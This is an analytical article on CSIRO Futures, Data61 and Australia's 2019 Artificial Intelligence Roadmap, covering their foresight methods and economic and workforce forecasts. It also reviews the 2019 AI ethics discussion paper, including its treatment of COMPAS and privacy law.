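# CSIRO Futures and Australia's 2019 Artificial Intelligence Roadmap

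## CSIRO Futures, Data61 and how each studies the future

The Commonwealth Scientific and Industrial Research Organisation (CSIRO) is Australia's national science agency. It marked its hundredth year in 2026 (CSIRO, *Our Centenary story*, 2026). *Future of work in 2035* (School of International Futures, 2024) reported that it had around 5,500 staff at more than 50 sites. Since 2009, some CSIRO staff have worked on strategic foresight, the structured study of possible futures to inform present decisions rather than to predict a single outcome. In 2019 this work produced two documents on artificial intelligence (AI) for the federal government: a discussion paper on AI ethics in April, and in November a roadmap for developing and using AI in Australia, titled *Artificial Intelligence: Solving problems, growing the economy and improving our quality of life*.

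Two CSIRO teams have done foresight work, so it is easy to credit the roadmap to the wrong one. CSIRO Futures, the agency's strategic and economic advisory arm, works for companies and governments. Data61 was CSIRO's data and digital research unit, and a foresight group within it led the 2019 work on AI.

### Where the confusion comes from

Stefan Hajkowicz, who later led Data61's foresight group, did his early work under the CSIRO Futures name. *Our Future World* (Hajkowicz, Cook and Littleboy, 2012) recounts that CSIRO started a foresight project in 2009 to guide its own long-range investment. Early in 2010, the CSIRO team presented its unfinished "megatrends" at a conference in Melbourne after a video link to an overseas consulting firm failed. CSIRO took the word from a 1982 book by John Naisbitt and uses it to mean a large, slow shift in society, the economy, technology or the environment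 that will shape decisions for decades. The first version, which PhysOrg's *Megatrends and megashocks* (2010) covered that April, had five megatrends and eight "megashocks", meaning sudden events such as the Asian tsunami.

Outside organisations wanted more of this work, so CSIRO set up a team called CSIRO Futures to provide it. The team's name is on the cover of the 2012 report, which Hajkowicz and colleagues describe as the team's flagship publication. They also thank two of its recent clients, the property group GPT and the Australian Sports Commission.

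By May 2016, Stefan Hajkowicz was no longer working under the CSIRO Futures name. In the acknowledgements of CSIRO's *Australia 2030* (2016), CSIRO Futures thanks "Dr Stefan Hajkowicz (CSIRO Data61)" for the megatrends. In 2022, Hajkowicz and a new set of co-authors retold the story of the failed video link without mentioning CSIRO Futures. Both teams can also claim some of the same early work. CSIRO named the Plastics and Chemicals Industries Association as a past client when it relaunched CSIRO Futures as a business service, and CSIRO's list of foresight reports, most of the later ones by Data61, includes two 2013 studies of that association's industry.

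### The advisory service and its scenarios

On 17 May 2016, CSIRO relaunched CSIRO Futures as a new advisory service for business under James Deverell, a consultant with 20 years' experience in technology strategy (CSIRO, 2016). InnovationAus, a technology news site, described CSIRO Futures as "recently formed", although the team existed before the new service. CSIRO planned to follow with roadmaps for five industries, including mining equipment, food, and oil and gas.

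According to CSIRO's page for prospective clients, the unit now sells strategy development, including roadmaps for new or established industries; economic analysis of markets, costs and technology investments; and technology scans that compare the technical options open to a client. Its clients are listed companies, multinationals and all levels of government. CSIRO's profile of the unit's leaders credits Deverell with overseeing national roadmaps on hydrogen, space and low-emission technology, but not AI.

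*Australia 2030*, which CSIRO published to mark the launch, is a good example of how the unit works. The team started with CSIRO's megatrends, added economic and environmental modelling from the agency's 2015 Australian National Outlook, and varied its assumptions about what governments and societies would decide. This produced four scenarios for Australia in 2030. The team made each one deliberately extreme, assigned no probabilities, and noted that the real future might combine several. For each of five industries in each scenario, it identified an area of growth, questions for managers and a technology that might help. Companies were meant to use this material to build their own scenarios, rank their options by impact and feasibility, and plan their research spending accordingly.

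AI matters most in the Digital DNA scenario, in which automation and algorithms have displaced almost half of all Australian jobs. The team took that figure from the Committee for Economic Development of Australia, a business-backed think tank. Some workers retrain and others leave the workforce. The team nonetheless rated the social impact as positive, with "income growth and quality of life remaining high for most Australians", but did not explain how this could be true after such large job losses. InnovationAus liked the report but complained that only one scenario in four was at all pessimistic. Digital DNA suggests that this complaint was, if anything, too mild.

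Sophie Vorrath criticised the report more sharply in RenewEconomy's *CSIRO buries its futures forecast in fossil fuel technologies*, arguing that its energy focus was on fossil fuel exports, in line with the government of the day, and that it barely mentioned climate change. Readers can check this against the report's pages on energy.

| Scenario | The world in 2030 | Growth area for oil, gas and energy | Example of a helpful technology |
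|---|---|---|---|
| Digital DNA | Digital services and knowledge drive the economy | Smart grids and energy services | Data systems for oil, gas and coal producers, and for the grid |
| Mining and dining | A second resources boom | Oil and gas | Sensors and analytics to monitor equipment |
| Clean and lean | Countries pursue growth and sustainability together | Renewable exports | Carbon capture for industry and coal-fired power plants |
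| Weathering the storm | Conflict and climate change disrupt trade | Coal exports | An engine that runs on coal slurry |

The growth areas do not support Vorrath, since only two of the four are fossil fuel exports. The technologies mostly do, because none of the four examples generates or stores renewable power. Even for Clean and lean, where renewables gain ground and oil and gas extraction shrinks, the team chose carbon capture. Vorrath's remark about climate change is too strong, because climate change is one of the causes of the turmoil in Weathering the storm and figures in the megatrends behind all four scenarios.

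### Client funding and independence

The 2016 service built on work for earlier clients, and CSIRO listed Woodside Petroleum among them. CSIRO's profile of the unit's energy lead also mentions scenarios for "a large oil and gas provider". These two facts give little support to Vorrath's criticism, because there is no evidence that a client paid for or edited *Australia 2030*, and CSIRO used the same scenarios to plan its own research for 2015 to 2020.

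The report's format is a more likely explanation. As InnovationAus quotes it, "for each combination of scenario and sector, growth opportunities exist". A team that has set out to find growth for the oil, gas and energy industry in every 2030 scenario will not conclude that part of the industry should close. A unit that sells growth strategies to companies would naturally take this approach, and it can shape the result without any pressure from a client. The figures in commissioned work may be sound, but the client generally chooses the question and scope, and the adviser would like to be hired again.

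Data61, like CSIRO Futures, does paid work for clients, so the two can't be divided into consultants and disinterested scientists. CSIRO's list of foresight reports names who commissioned most of them, including the Queensland government, the health promotion agency VicHealth, the patent office IP Australia and GPT. The Department of Employment, the Australian Computer Society and ANZ Bank funded a well-known Data61 study of the future of work. CSIRO's *Our Future World* web page also offers strategy workshops based on the megatrends and advice from Hajkowicz and his co-author Claire Naughtin. The federal government commissioned the 2019 roadmap through the department responsible for industry, which was also the roadmap's most important reader.

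### Data61 and the megatrends method

Data61 was formed after the federal government cut funding to National ICT Australia (NICTA), a research centre dating from 2002. The government announced in May 2014 that the funding would end after June 2016. According to the CSIRO Staff Association, the agency's union, long talks followed, with a merger proposal in April 2015 and confirmation that August that NICTA would join CSIRO's digital research division to form Data61. Adrian Turner, an entrepreneur who had spent 18 years in Silicon Valley, took charge, hoping to combine NICTA's start-up culture with CSIRO's range of disciplines, as Electronics Online reported in *CSIRO and NICTA join forces to create new digital research entity*. His successor, Jon Whittle, was titled director instead of chief executive and had no seat on CSIRO's executive team. InnovationAus, in *Data61’s Whittle marks a change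 in focus*, interpreted this as a sign that data science had become a lower priority for the agency.

Most of the unit's scientists worked on machine learning, robotics and similar subjects, so the foresight group was somewhat unusual. Hajkowicz told Mechanical Dolphin's *Scenario Planning* that his team used AI to analyse data and "turn it into stories that help you to make choices". For its study of work, for example, which ran for a year from March 2015, the group reviewed existing research on labour markets, interviewed experts, and scored every Australian occupation for how easily digital technology could replace it. It then took draft scenarios to a workshop of around 70 people. The January 2016 report described possible futures for 2035 and made no specific policy recommendations.

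Naughtin, Hajkowicz and colleagues (2022) give the fullest account of the method in *Our Future World*. They first decide on the question and its scope. They then scan academic papers, official and industry reports, databases and news for trends, sort these into geopolitical, economic, environmental, social and technological categories, and consult experts inside and outside CSIRO. They keep the trends that seem relevant and well supported, and group those with common causes or effects into megatrends. Finally, they write up the megatrends as a narrative and use it to inform decisions.

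The method's weak point is how the researchers select trends. The report by Naughtin and colleagues has hundreds of references, and according to ANZIIF's *Our Future World* (2022), a summary for the insurance industry, Hajkowicz said that the researchers had analysed thousands of data points. But the report gives no rule for scoring a trend, no list of the trends the researchers dropped and no probabilities. Another team could follow the same steps and arrive at different megatrends, and there would be no way to say which set was better.

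Theirs has seven, looking out to 2042:

- Adapting to a changing climate
- Leaner, cleaner and greener (net zero, biodiversity and efficient use of resources)
- The escalating health imperative
- Geopolitical shifts
- Diving into digital
- Increasingly autonomous (AI and autonomous systems)
- Unlocking the human dimension (trust, diversity and transparency)

None of the six megatrends of 2012 was about AI, and in the 2015 version, as CSIRO Futures summarised it in *Australia 2030*, AI was one item in a list under "Digital immersion". Naughtin and colleagues pair "Increasingly autonomous" with a forerunner from 2012, "The innovation imperative", but the 2012 report has no megatrend of that name. Australian Geographic's *These megatrends will shape Australia’s future* found that several of the 2012 projections had come true, such as ageing populations and people living more of their lives online,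 while the pandemic and worsening relations between countries could hardly have been predicted.

### What the 2022 megatrends say about AI

"Diving into digital" groups AI with sensors, robotics and fast computing. Naughtin and colleagues cite estimates that the next wave of digital innovation will generate A$10–15 trillion worldwide, and that technologies already on the market could contribute A$140–250 billion to Australia's GDP by 2025. They put the value Australia had captured from digital innovation at 7.4% of GDP, compared with 11.2% in other advanced economies. Australia would also need about 6.5 million more digital workers by 2025, a 79% increase on 2020.

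"Increasingly autonomous" deals with AI directly, and much of it measures research activity. The number of peer-reviewed AI publications grew nearly twelvefold between 2000 and 2019, and their share of all publications rose from 0.8% to 3.8%. China produced 22.4% of AI publications in 2019, the European Union 16.4% and the United States 14.6%. The market research firm International Data Corporation expected the global AI market to grow from A$455 billion in 2021 to A$665 billion in 2024. But Australia's overall research spending fell from 2.1% of GDP in 2011–12 to 1.8% in 2019–20. All Australian organisations together spent A$35.6 billion on research that year, less than either Amazon or Alphabet.

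According to the paper, 68% of Australians did not trust AI systems, but 72–81% would be willing to use one with safeguards such as independent ethics reviews.

The report gathers these numbers carefully from other sources, and most of them describe the past or the size of a market. It is much less definite about what AI will be able to do. It expects AI to "augment, not replace, human scientists". For the 2020s, it repeats three possibilities from historians of the field: growth continues, levels off or gives way to another "winter" of low investment. It does not choose between them. Foresight of this kind is not supposed to, but a government deciding how much to spend on AI would still want the report's judgement of which is most likely.

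### Who wrote the AI reports

CSIRO credits the 2019 roadmap to Data61, and the roadmap's own citation names Data61, the consultancy AlphaBeta and a Queensland government office. Neither mentions CSIRO Futures. Data61 also prepared the ethics discussion paper. CSIRO Futures was working on a different project that year, and in June its director presented a new edition of the Australian National Outlook (Deverell, 2019).

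Later reports are often credited only to "CSIRO", so the authors' names are a better guide to which group produced them. The policy library APO lists Naughtin as an author of *Australia's artificial intelligence ecosystem: catalysing an AI industry*. The 2025 update, *Australia’s artificial intelligence ecosystem* (Bratanova, Hajkowicz and colleagues, 2025), was published with the National AI Centre, the federal body that promotes AI adoption by business. Alexandra Bratanova also led a study of AI in insurance with the Insurance Council of Australia, as The Australia Today reported in *CSIRO report shows how AI could help insurers predict risks*. All three researchers co-wrote the 2022 megatrends report, so Data61's foresight group connects the megatrends work to the AI reports. CSIRO now cites the national reports when it offers strategic advice on AI to agencies and companies, in *Our AI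 capabilities and projects*. It also prepared an AI industry report for the trade agency Austrade, according to CSIRO (2025).

### The two teams in 2026

Data61 no longer exists as a separate unit. Whittle and the head of CSIRO's Manufacturing unit both left in late 2025, and in May 2026 CSIRO (2026) announced that it was combining the two units as CSIRO Technology and would phase out the Data61 brand. By the union's count, about 120 people had left Data61 since July 2024. Its breakdown lists 59 resignations, 42 contracts that ended without renewal, seven retirements and ten casual staff, a total of 118. Early-career researchers were the largest group. The union says CSIRO admitted to the figure of 120 in November 2025, but a CSIRO spokesperson would not confirm it to InnovationAus in April 2026.

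The foresight work appears to have continued after the merger. In September 2026 CSIRO announced *The Future We Choose* (2026), a report for the mental health charity Beyond Blue on the forces shaping the next decade, and filed the announcement under the Technology unit.

CSIRO Futures kept its name and was still publishing in mid-2026. In *Ag2050 next steps*, Carranceja, Jarrett and colleagues (2026) described a workshop where more than 45 people from farming, government and research used CSIRO's scenarios for agriculture in 2050 to identify urgent decisions. They proposed six projects, two of them on digital tools and AI for farming. The team used AI tools to help plan the workshop materials and combine the results.

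## The 2019 AI Roadmap and its forecasts

In its May 2018 budget, the federal government announced A$29.9 million for AI and machine learning. The package covered joint industry research projects, PhD scholarships and learning in schools. It also called for a technology roadmap, a standards framework and a national ethics framework. The roadmap, *Artificial intelligence* (Hajkowicz, Karimi and colleagues, 2019), came out 18 months later. It aims to guide future investment and start a national discussion, so it advises the government but is not binding.

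A steering committee from industry, government and community organisations guided the work, and hundreds of people attended workshops in Sydney, Brisbane, Melbourne and Perth. Eight experts reviewed the drafts, including five from Data61 and two from the Queensland University of Technology, whose farm robot receives considerable praise in the roadmap.

The team also surveyed 72 AI start-ups. By their own account, 84% of them (about 60) were adapting or developing new algorithms rather than only using ready-made AI tools. Hajkowicz and colleagues do not explain how they chose the sample. The start-ups complained about finding skilled staff, raising money, cautious customers and access to markets. The team also counted 285 uses of AI in Australia: 152 by companies, 93 by governments and 40 by research organisations. AI was clearly in use in many places by 2019. But the roadmap's main advice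 depends on where Australia was strongest, and the count doesn't show this because the team did not break it down by field.

### Choosing the specialisations

The advice was to concentrate on a few fields of application, which the roadmap calls specialisations. Hajkowicz and colleagues looked for fields where Australia already had an advantage, where AI could help with a large national problem, and where other countries might buy the solution. They settled on three:

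- Health, ageing and disability. Health spending had reached A$181 billion a year and was growing faster than national income. Australian researchers had developed a bionic eye and software to help doctors in a hospital trauma bay.
- Cities, towns and infrastructure. Congestion cost an estimated A$16.5 billion in 2015, and 1,137 people died on the roads in 2018. An Australian system for coordinating traffic lights was in use in 27 countries.
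- Natural resources and environment, which takes in farming, mining, fisheries, forestry and conservation.

Mining and farm robotics, part of the third field, show how the tests worked. Both industries had clear national problems. The median age of Australian farmers was 56, compared with 39 for all workers, and the farm workforce had shrunk by 23,000 in a decade. Twenty-five weed species had become resistant to herbicides. In mining, the gold content of ore had fallen from around 30 grams per tonne in the late 1800s to about 3, and new deposits were getting more expensive to find. Both industries were also dangerous. Farming, forestry and fishing had 16.9 deaths a year per 100,000 workers and mining had 4, compared with 2.1 across all industries.

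The evidence of existing strength is better for mining than for farming. In Western Australia, Rio Tinto had 140 automated trucks, and Fortescue had 112, with a reported productivity gain of 30%. Most new underground coal mines in Australia used CSIRO's technology for automating longwall mining, in which a machine shears coal from a long face. The main example in farming is AgBot II, the Queensland university's solar-powered robot, which finds and removes weeds. The university itself estimated that the robot could save farmers A$1.3 billion a year.

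The argument is weak on the export test. Hajkowicz and colleagues note that the world will need more food and that new mines will open in Africa, Asia and South America. They also say that Australia's mining equipment and services companies earn A$90 billion and export to more than 200 countries, though that country count comes from an industry body and exceeds the number of UN member states. These points concern demand for food, minerals and mining services in general, rather than for AI. Australia's many driverless trucks show that its miners are good at using automation, but not that they have automation to sell. The best evidence of exports is that five global mining companies had licensed the longwall technology, though the roadmap presents this as an example of capability.

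The team published no scores and no list of fields that failed, and called its analysis "early and emerging". AlphaBeta's *Digital Innovation* (2018) had in effect made some of the choice a year earlier. Data61 commissioned that study from AlphaBeta, the consultancy that later co-wrote the roadmap. AlphaBeta picked eight digital opportunities for Australia, five of which fit within the roadmap's three fields: precision healthcare, data-driven urban management, security for physical infrastructure, digital agriculture, and smarter mineral exploration and production. The other three were supply chain integrity, "proactive government" and legal informatics (the automation of legal and compliance work). AlphaBeta expected the Asia-Pacific market for legal informatics to reach A$10–15 billion by 2028, compared with A$5–10 billion for urban management. Hajkowicz and colleagues do not explain why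 they included urban management but not legal informatics.

### Strategies and foundations

Specialisation is also the first of three development strategies in the roadmap. Hajkowicz and colleagues support it with studies of 20 OECD countries from 1975 to 1990 and of the European Union from 1969 to 1998, both of which found that more technologically specialised economies grew faster. This is some evidence for specialising, but little evidence for having a government pick the fields. In the roadmap's own case studies, Pittsburgh moved from making steel to steel technology with the help of a government strategy, while the technology cluster around Cambridge in England grew with hardly any central direction. The team acknowledges the danger of backing the wrong field and wants room for unplanned discoveries.

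The second strategy is mission-directed research, which starts from a measurable national goal. The roadmap's example is a British plan to use AI and other innovations to diagnose 50,000 more cancers at an early stage. The third strategy is to build "ecosystems", networks that connect existing companies and research groups, so that Australia would not need a new central institute.

Whatever the strategy, the team thought Australia would need certain foundations:

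- more AI specialists, and help for other workers to change careers or learn new skills
- access to good data, with rules for using private information
- public trust in AI
- more research, since Australia spent 1.9% of GDP on research and development against an OECD average of 2.4%
- better digital infrastructure and cybersecurity, especially in rural areas where farm robots would otherwise lack a connection
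- technical and ethical standards

It's hard to object to anything on this list, partly because it comes without costs, deadlines or anyone responsible for each item.

### The reception in November 2019

Karen Andrews, the industry minister, launched the roadmap at Techtonic, a national AI summit in Canberra. The opposition complained mainly about funding. Riley reported in *AI roadmap points to co-creation* that Clare O'Neil, Labor's innovation spokeswoman, called the government's AI policy late and under-resourced. She compared the government's A$29.9 million over four years with France's A$2.4 billion over five, and calculated that Australia's funding was 0.1% of what China was investing. The roadmap's survey of other countries rather supports her, since it found that 14 advanced economies had announced A$86 billion in AI programmes, most of it public money.

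Larry Marshall, CSIRO's chief executive, accepted that Australia was late. He told Riley that the country couldn't "boil the ocean" and should put more effort into "fewer, bigger things", and mentioned that CSIRO was spending A$19 million on its own AI projects. This is a reasonable case for specialising on a small budget, but it doesn't address O'Neil's point that the budget was too small.

The trade press was sceptical too. iTnews, in *Data61's new roadmap touts AI as national panacea*, remarked that a visionary document was "handily" full of examples already on the market or close to it. Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, wrote of "heady projections and aspirational forecasts". It quoted Mary-Anne Williams of the University of Technology Sydney, who argued in a journal article that there was little independent evidence that Australia "punches above its weight"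 in AI. It also cited a Deloitte survey in which only 22% of Australian companies hoped to use AI to widen a lead or leap ahead of competitors, compared with 55% in China. Williams's objection is more serious for the roadmap, because existing strength was one of its three tests and the evidence for that strength was mostly good examples.

Andrews responded to worries about employment by saying that "AI will mean more jobs, not less", and Hajkowicz made the same prediction in the news release from CSIRO (2019). The team had not modelled this, and the roadmap's figure for net job creation comes from a World Economic Forum estimate that AI would displace 75 million jobs and create 133 million worldwide by 2022.

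### Where the billions came from

The roadmap's economic projections also came from earlier work. The best known, from a 2018 study by AlphaBeta, is that digital technologies, including AI, could be worth A$315 billion to Australia.

AlphaBeta defined digital innovation broadly, including personal computers, software platforms and internet connections as well as autonomous robots and AI. It began with the gap between what Australia and other advanced economies had gained from digital innovation. It then estimated what Australia would gain over ten years if it gradually closed that gap by investing more in digital equipment, using it more productively, and building up its digital industries and exports. AlphaBeta discounted future gains by 10% a year, so a dollar earned ten years later counts as about 39 cents, and added everything up. The total is gross, meaning AlphaBeta did not subtract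 any business that digital firms would take from older ones.

The A$315 billion is a ten-year total for all digital technology, conditional on Australia catching up with its peers. Nobody worked out how much of it was due to AI. Hajkowicz and colleagues usually describe it as the value "by 2028", which fits a decade starting in September 2018 but could easily be mistaken for an annual amount. In a passage on careers, they date the same figure to 2020–2030, apparently by mistake. Marshall also changed the condition, saying in the CSIRO release that the economy could grow by A$315 billion "if we coordinate our AI activities nationally", which is much easier than what AlphaBeta had assumed.

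The roadmap also includes a narrower estimate for Australia from the consultancy McKinsey, which put the contribution of automation at A$30–60 billion by 2025, under a quarter of what it expected from digital technologies overall. Hajkowicz and colleagues treat automation as a part of AI. McKinsey's automation estimate is a better guide to the value of AI than the A$315 billion, but the roadmap gives it one sentence in the economics chapter and omits it from the "quick facts" at the front.

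For the world economy, the roadmap uses the consultancy PwC's figure of A$22.17 trillion by 2030. Marshall's foreword gives $13 trillion by the same year, without a source. According to the roadmap's notes, amounts are in Australian dollars unless otherwise stated, which would make his figure about 40% lower than PwC's. The difference would be smaller if he meant US dollars. Either way, the two figures are very different and appear within a few pages of each other, with no guidance on which to use.

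### The workforce forecast

Hajkowicz and colleagues made their own forecast for AI workers, using more than 4 million Australian job advertisements published since 2014. They classed 5,200 of these as closely related to AI and, after combining them with other datasets, estimated that Australia had 650 AI specialists in 2014 and 6,600 in 2019. They forecast that industry would need between 32,000 and 161,000 by 2030, and attributed the wide range to uncertainty about scientific progress and how quickly companies would adopt AI. They did not explain how they converted advertisements into a number of workers, or what they assumed at either end of the range.

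Going from 6,600 to 32,000 in 11 years requires growth of about 15% a year, and reaching 161,000 requires about 34%. Neither rate is implausible compared with the 59% a year that the team's own estimates imply for the previous five years, though it is much easier to grow quickly from a base of 650.

Australia produced about 5,000 domestic graduates in information technology each year. If all of them went into AI, they would add 55,000 workers by 2030, enough to meet the low end of the forecast demand but only about a third of the high end. The team therefore looked to retraining, and estimated that 500,000 people already working in information technology had suitable foundations.

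The roadmap is less clear about who counts as a specialist. Its forecast covers computer vision, robotics, language technologies, data science and other areas of AI. But as evidence that supply was already falling short, it cites an estimate that Australia had 301,000 data scientists in 2017. The figure of 6,600 would be far too low if all of those people were AI specialists, and if they weren't, a shortage of data scientists is only indirect evidence of a shortage of AI specialists.

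Some summaries of the forecast also misstate it. The executive summary gives the range correctly, but according to the quick facts, industry needs "up to 161,000 new specialist AI workers". That figure was the whole forecast workforce, including the 6,600 people already in it, and the quick facts omit the bottom of the range. Information Age kept the range but wrote of an "additional" 32,000 to 161,000 workers. Subtracting the existing workers makes little difference at the top of the range but reduces the bottom to 25,400, so the magazine's lower figure is about a quarter too high.

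The Tech Council of Australia, which represents the technology industry, published a later headcount in *Meeting the AI Skills Boom* (2024), sponsored by Microsoft, LinkedIn and Workday. The report started from the roadmap's figures and added people who support AI in other occupations, such as sales and law.

| Year | Roadmap | Tech Council, technology occupations | Tech Council, all occupations |
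|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 650 | 650 | 810 |
| 2019 | 6,600 | 6,600 | 8,200 |
| 2023 | 11,700–21,100 (if growth is steady) | 27,000 | 33,600 |
| 2030 | 32,000–161,000 | 161,000 | 200,000 |

If the 2023 estimate is accurate, the workforce was already ahead of the roadmap's fastest path that year, and would need to grow by only 2.5% a year to reach 32,000 by 2030, or by 29% a year to reach 161,000. But the estimate draws on official labour statistics and LinkedIn data, so some of the fourfold increase since 2019 may come from the change of method. The council's 2030 figure is the top of the roadmap's range plus 39,000 workers in other occupations, so it does not independently support the roadmap's forecast. In every year, the number in other occupations is about 24% of the number in technology occupations, which looks more like a fixed ratio than a separate count. The council also had a reason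 to prefer the higher number, since it was arguing for easier skilled migration and more support for retraining.

Job advertisements suggest slower growth. Bratanova and colleagues found that the share of Australian postings that listed AI skills rose from 0.2% in 2015 to 0.9% in 2024, or roughly 18% a year. In postings for information technology professionals, the share rose from 3.0% in 2019 to 4.8% in 2021, but only to 5.1% by 2024. These figures measure shares of vacancies, so they can't establish how many specialists are employed. They do make it harder to believe that the workforce quadrupled in four years, and I would tentatively place the growth of demand near the bottom of the roadmap's range.

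The definitions also differ. The 5,200 advertisements in the roadmap were about 0.13% of the total for 2014 to 2019. Bratanova and colleagues found a higher share for 2015 alone, so they probably counted more kinds of job. They included any posting that mentioned at least one of more than 300 terms. By 2024 these postings included jobs for authors and editors to train generative AI models, and for glaziers to recalibrate driver-assistance systems after replacing a windscreen. Few of these workers would have counted as AI specialists under the roadmap's definition.

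### The specialisations against later data

The same postings show which industries are looking for AI skills. Matching industries to the roadmap's fields is approximate, because a software company that works for miners may count as a professional services firm.

| Industry | Roadmap field | Share of postings in 2019 | Share in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health care and social assistance | Health | 0.3% | 0.8% |
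| Construction | Cities | 0.2% | 1.0% |
| Electricity, gas, water and waste | Cities | 1.0% | 1.1% |
| Transport, postal and warehousing | Cities | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| Agriculture, forestry and fishing | Natural resources | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Mining | Natural resources | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| Information media and telecommunications | None | 2.9% | 4.2% |
| Education and training | None | 2.1% | 2.6% |
| Professional, scientific and technical services | None | 2.9% | 2.3% |
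| Financial and insurance services | None | 1.8% | 2.1% |

Demand in health, construction and farming grew quickly from a very low level. Demand in mining, the roadmap's best example of existing strength, did not change. The four industries with the highest shares in 2024 were all outside the three specialisations. The same four, along with wholesale trade, also had the highest shares in 2019.

Companies show a similar split. Bratanova and colleagues sampled 1,533 Australian companies that develop or use AI. Among the 412 public companies, the largest groups were energy, raw materials and utilities, with 82, and healthcare, with 77. This fits the roadmap well, as does West Perth, where 17 of the 29 AI companies worked in energy and resources. But most of the public companies use AI rather than develop it. The 1,121 private companies are more likely to develop products, and they are concentrated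 in other fields, with 494 in business processes and support services, 346 in IT infrastructure and 255 in media and marketing. A company can appear in more than one group. Healthcare is more common among the newest firms, with 64 of the 339 founded in the past five years.

Patent data are more favourable to the roadmap. Bratanova and colleagues compared Australia's AI patents in each industry with the world pattern, using an index in which 1 is the global norm. Specialised construction work, such as site preparation and electrical installation, scored highest at 1.90, which supports the choice of cities and infrastructure. They conclude that Australian AI is growing "organically" out of industries where the country was already strong. Hajkowicz was a joint first author of the study, so it is not an independent check on his earlier advice. The growth might also have happened without any roadmap.

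The export test is still the hardest to judge, because counts of companies, vacancies and patents do not measure what Australia sells abroad. The closest evidence is discouraging. Between 2015 and 2024, Australia produced 2.3% of the world's AI research publications but only 0.18% of its AI patents.

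## The 2019 ethics discussion paper and its critics

The national ethics framework in the 2018 budget began with a Data61 draft, *Artificial Intelligence: Australia's Ethics Framework*. The industry department funded the draft and released it on 5 April 2019. Eight CSIRO researchers wrote it (Dawson, Schleiger and colleagues, 2019). Hajkowicz was the corresponding author, and Dawson also worked on the roadmap.

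The department argued that Australia would need public trust to benefit from AI, and that ethical design was one way to earn it. It took written submissions until 31 May and asked seven questions, beginning with whether the proposed principles were the right ones and whether anything was missing. The consultancy Salinger Privacy (2019) counted 130 submissions.

Dawson and colleagues covered only civilian uses of AI. They wanted to apply existing ethics and human rights law to AI rather than invent a new ethics, and they worked mainly from case studies. Many of the people they consulted feared that too much regulation would drive innovation offshore.

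### Principles, tools and risk tables

The draft had eight principles:

- Net benefits: an AI system must do people more good than it costs them.
- Do no harm: nobody may design civilian AI to harm or deceive people, and those who use it should minimise bad outcomes.
- Legal compliance: the system must obey all relevant laws.
- Privacy protection: the system must keep private data confidential and prevent harmful breaches.
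- Fairness: the system must not discriminate unfairly, which requires particular care over bias in training data.
- Transparency and explainability: people must know when an algorithm affects them and what information it uses.
- Contestability: people must have an efficient way to challenge an algorithm's use or output.
- Accountability: the people and organisations behind an algorithm should be identifiable and answer for its effects.

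The last two principles, contestability and accountability, appear in two versions. In the executive summary, people can contest any algorithm that affects them, and accountability extends to unintended effects. In the framework chapter, people can contest an algorithm only if it affects them significantly, and the accountability principle doesn't mention unintended effects. This omission matters because most of the harm in the case studies was unintended.

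Dawson and colleagues proposed nine tools for putting the principles into practice: impact assessments, internal or external reviews, risk assessments, best-practice guidelines, industry standards, collaboration between business and universities, regular monitoring, ways to appeal, and public consultation. Organisations would choose whichever suited their system.

Only the risk assessment has a worked method. A team first rates its system on eight factors, such as how much private data it uses, whether it could injure someone and how many people it affects. The team then uses a grid to combine the likelihood and consequence of harm into a risk level of low, moderate, high or extreme. Low risk requires internal monitoring, testing and a look at industry standards. High risk also requires external review, legal advice and a detailed plan for appeals, among other things. The only entry for extreme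 risk is "Unacceptable risk".

The tables are inconsistent. The grid requires a likelihood rating from "rare" to "almost certain", but the two factors meant to supply it use ratings from the consequence scale, such as "minor" and "critical". The grid also has a column for moderate consequences, a rating that none of the eight factors can receive. Dawson and colleagues called the method a preliminary example, and any team using it would have to resolve these problems itself.

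### COMPAS under the eight principles

COMPAS is a commercial tool used to advise judges in many US courts on sentencing and probation. It gives each defendant a score out of ten for their risk of reoffending, based on 137 questions. As Dawson and colleagues recount, the non-profit newsroom ProPublica found that black people were twice as likely as white people to be wrongly labelled high risk for violent reoffending. Northpointe, the developer, replied that black and white people with the same score reoffended at the same rate.

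ProPublica and Northpointe can both be right. Suppose that 60 of 100 people in one group reoffend, and 30 of 100 in another. A tool flags 40 people in the first group and 20 in the second, and 75% of those flagged in each group reoffend, so the tool is fair by Northpointe's measure. But it has wrongly flagged 10 of the 40 people in the first group who do not reoffend (25%), and only 5 of the 70 in the second (7%). No tool can treat two such groups equally on every measure unless its predictions are perfect. Dawson and colleagues accept that some definitions of fairness contradict each other, but their fairness principle does not specify one, so ProPublica and Northpointe could both appeal to it.

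The transparency principle requires less than it seems to. A court could comply by telling defendants that it uses COMPAS and listing the 137 questions, even if Northpointe kept secret how it weighs the answers. Contestability would help a defendant more, although it is hard to dispute a score without knowing how the tool calculates it. Dawson and colleagues do not list contestability among the principles most relevant to COMPAS, though they do for a similar case in Houston, where a school district used secret software to dismiss teachers and stopped using it after their union went to court.

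On a natural reading, the risk tables rule out COMPAS. A score that affects many people's human rights and leaves them no recourse has critical consequences, so any likelihood above "rare" makes the risk extreme. Yet in discussing the case, Dawson and colleagues suggest that such tools could be valuable with suitable transparency and accountability.

In their submissions, Carolyn McKay and the University of Melbourne (2019) asked whether courts should use such tools at all. McKay argued that criminal justice needs a further principle, legitimacy, because people obey and trust the law partly for its moral authority. The university pointed out that the draft treats fairness only as non-discrimination, though a tool could treat every group alike and still be an unfair way to decide someone's sentence.

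### Privacy law and ethical questions

Anna Johnston, a former deputy privacy commissioner of New South Wales, wrote Salinger Privacy's submission with two other privacy specialists. She compared the draft to an ethical guide to birthday parties that covers noise laws, napkins and tsunamis but leaves out the guests, the food and whether you have to invite your boorish brother-in-law.

The legal part of their argument is detailed and convincing. Australian privacy law protects "personal information", which is much broader than the draft's "private data". The draft also treats consent as the main safeguard, when in law it is one of several exceptions to limits on what organisations may do with information. Developers often train AI on records collected for another purpose, such as treating patients. The law generally forbids this reuse unless an exception applies, and asking everyone in a large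 dataset for consent is rarely practical. The most likely exception is for research, which can require approval from an ethics committee. The submission criticised the draft for leaving this process out.

Johnston and her colleagues wanted the framework to get the law right and then address harder questions, such as whether it is acceptable to train facial recognition on photos from a public website, or whether a company may single someone out for worse treatment if it never learns their name. The complaint that the draft contains no real ethics goes too far. Dawson and colleagues do ask ethical questions, such as what should happen to coma patients who an AI system predicts are unlikely to recover, though they raise more of these questions than they answer.

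Roger Clarke, a consultant and visiting professor, signed this submission, and the University of Melbourne and the Gradient Institute, a research body for ethical AI, both referred the department to it. Their agreement with it on privacy therefore counts for less than four independent opinions would.

### Gaps in the principles

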